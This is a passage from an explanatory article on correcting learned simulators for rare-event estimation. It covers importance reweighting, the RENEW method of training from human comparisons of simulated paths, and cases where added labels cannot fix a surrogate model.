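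$$\int e(x)^2\,\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\,f(x)\,dx = \int e(x)^2\,g(x)\,dx$$

The left side averages over the existing data, and the right side is the error relevant to the sampler. In a simulated search for better superconductors, the refocused models generally led to better designs.

Reweighting the recorded data to match the sampler's distribution leaves fewer effective examples the further that distribution is from the data. With 100,000 examples from a standard normal distribution, the weighted data are equivalent to about 1,800 equally weighted examples if the sampler's distribution is centred on 2, and to a few dozen if it is centred on 4. If the record doesn't include the event or what leads up to it, there are no relevant examples to weight more heavily.

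### Asking people which path looks real

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose human judgement as a source of labels. A person sees two simulated paths and picks the more physically realistic one. If the model gives the paths probabilities $L_0$ and $L_1$, training treats the chance of picking the first as

$$\frac{L_0}{L_0+L_1}$$

and adjusts the model to make the actual choices more likely. RENEW starts its comparisons from states where an ensemble disagrees.

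With 1,600 comparisons, RENEW raised the share of correct predictions in a 10-by-10 maze from 88% to 97%, while comparisons from randomly chosen states raised it to 93%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 comparisons from random states made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. But comparisons carry little information, and a model trained on them from scratch needed about a million to match one trained on 1,000 real transitions.

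A program that knew the true rules, not a person, made every choice in these experiments. Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that people could do the same for "coarse, obvious violations", such as an object passing through a wall, and cite a benchmark in which human annotators reliably spotted physical errors in generated video. People can probably recognise many spurious events, including some nobody has seen before, because they already know basic physical facts, such as that walls are solid.

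Judging an unprecedented event that breaks no obvious rule is much harder. A storm deeper than any on record may look wrong only because it is new. Even a perfect judge would distort the model's probabilities by comparing common paths with rare ones. Suppose one path is a million times more likely than another. For the model to learn that ratio, the judge would have to pick the rare path about once in a million comparisons. A sensible person would pick the common one every time, and each answer would push the rare path's probability closer to zero. Comparisons are therefore safer for teaching the model which paths are possible than for teaching it how often they occur.

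### Where new labels do not help

A repaired model cannot be more accurate than its labels. *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* makes this point about learned potentials, which reproduce the errors of the quantum method that supplied their data. In weather, labels for an unprecedented storm would have to come from a physics-based model, because nobody can start the real atmosphere from a chosen state.

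Retraining can also introduce errors where the model was previously accurate, as it did in Sokoban. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a common safeguard, mixing old training data into each new round. A rare-event estimate needs a further check, because the new errors may be on another route to the same event. After each repair, the sampler should therefore start again from ordinary states instead of continuing from its latest finds.

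Adding labels can't fix every missed route. In the glare example, engineers could add images of the one-in-a-million glare to the camera surrogate's training data in their true proportion. The surrogate's inputs don't distinguish those images from ordinary ones, so its predicted miss rate would rise from 1% by only about a millionth, and its crash estimate would hardly change. More labels can't repair the surrogate unless it also gets an input that does distinguish them.
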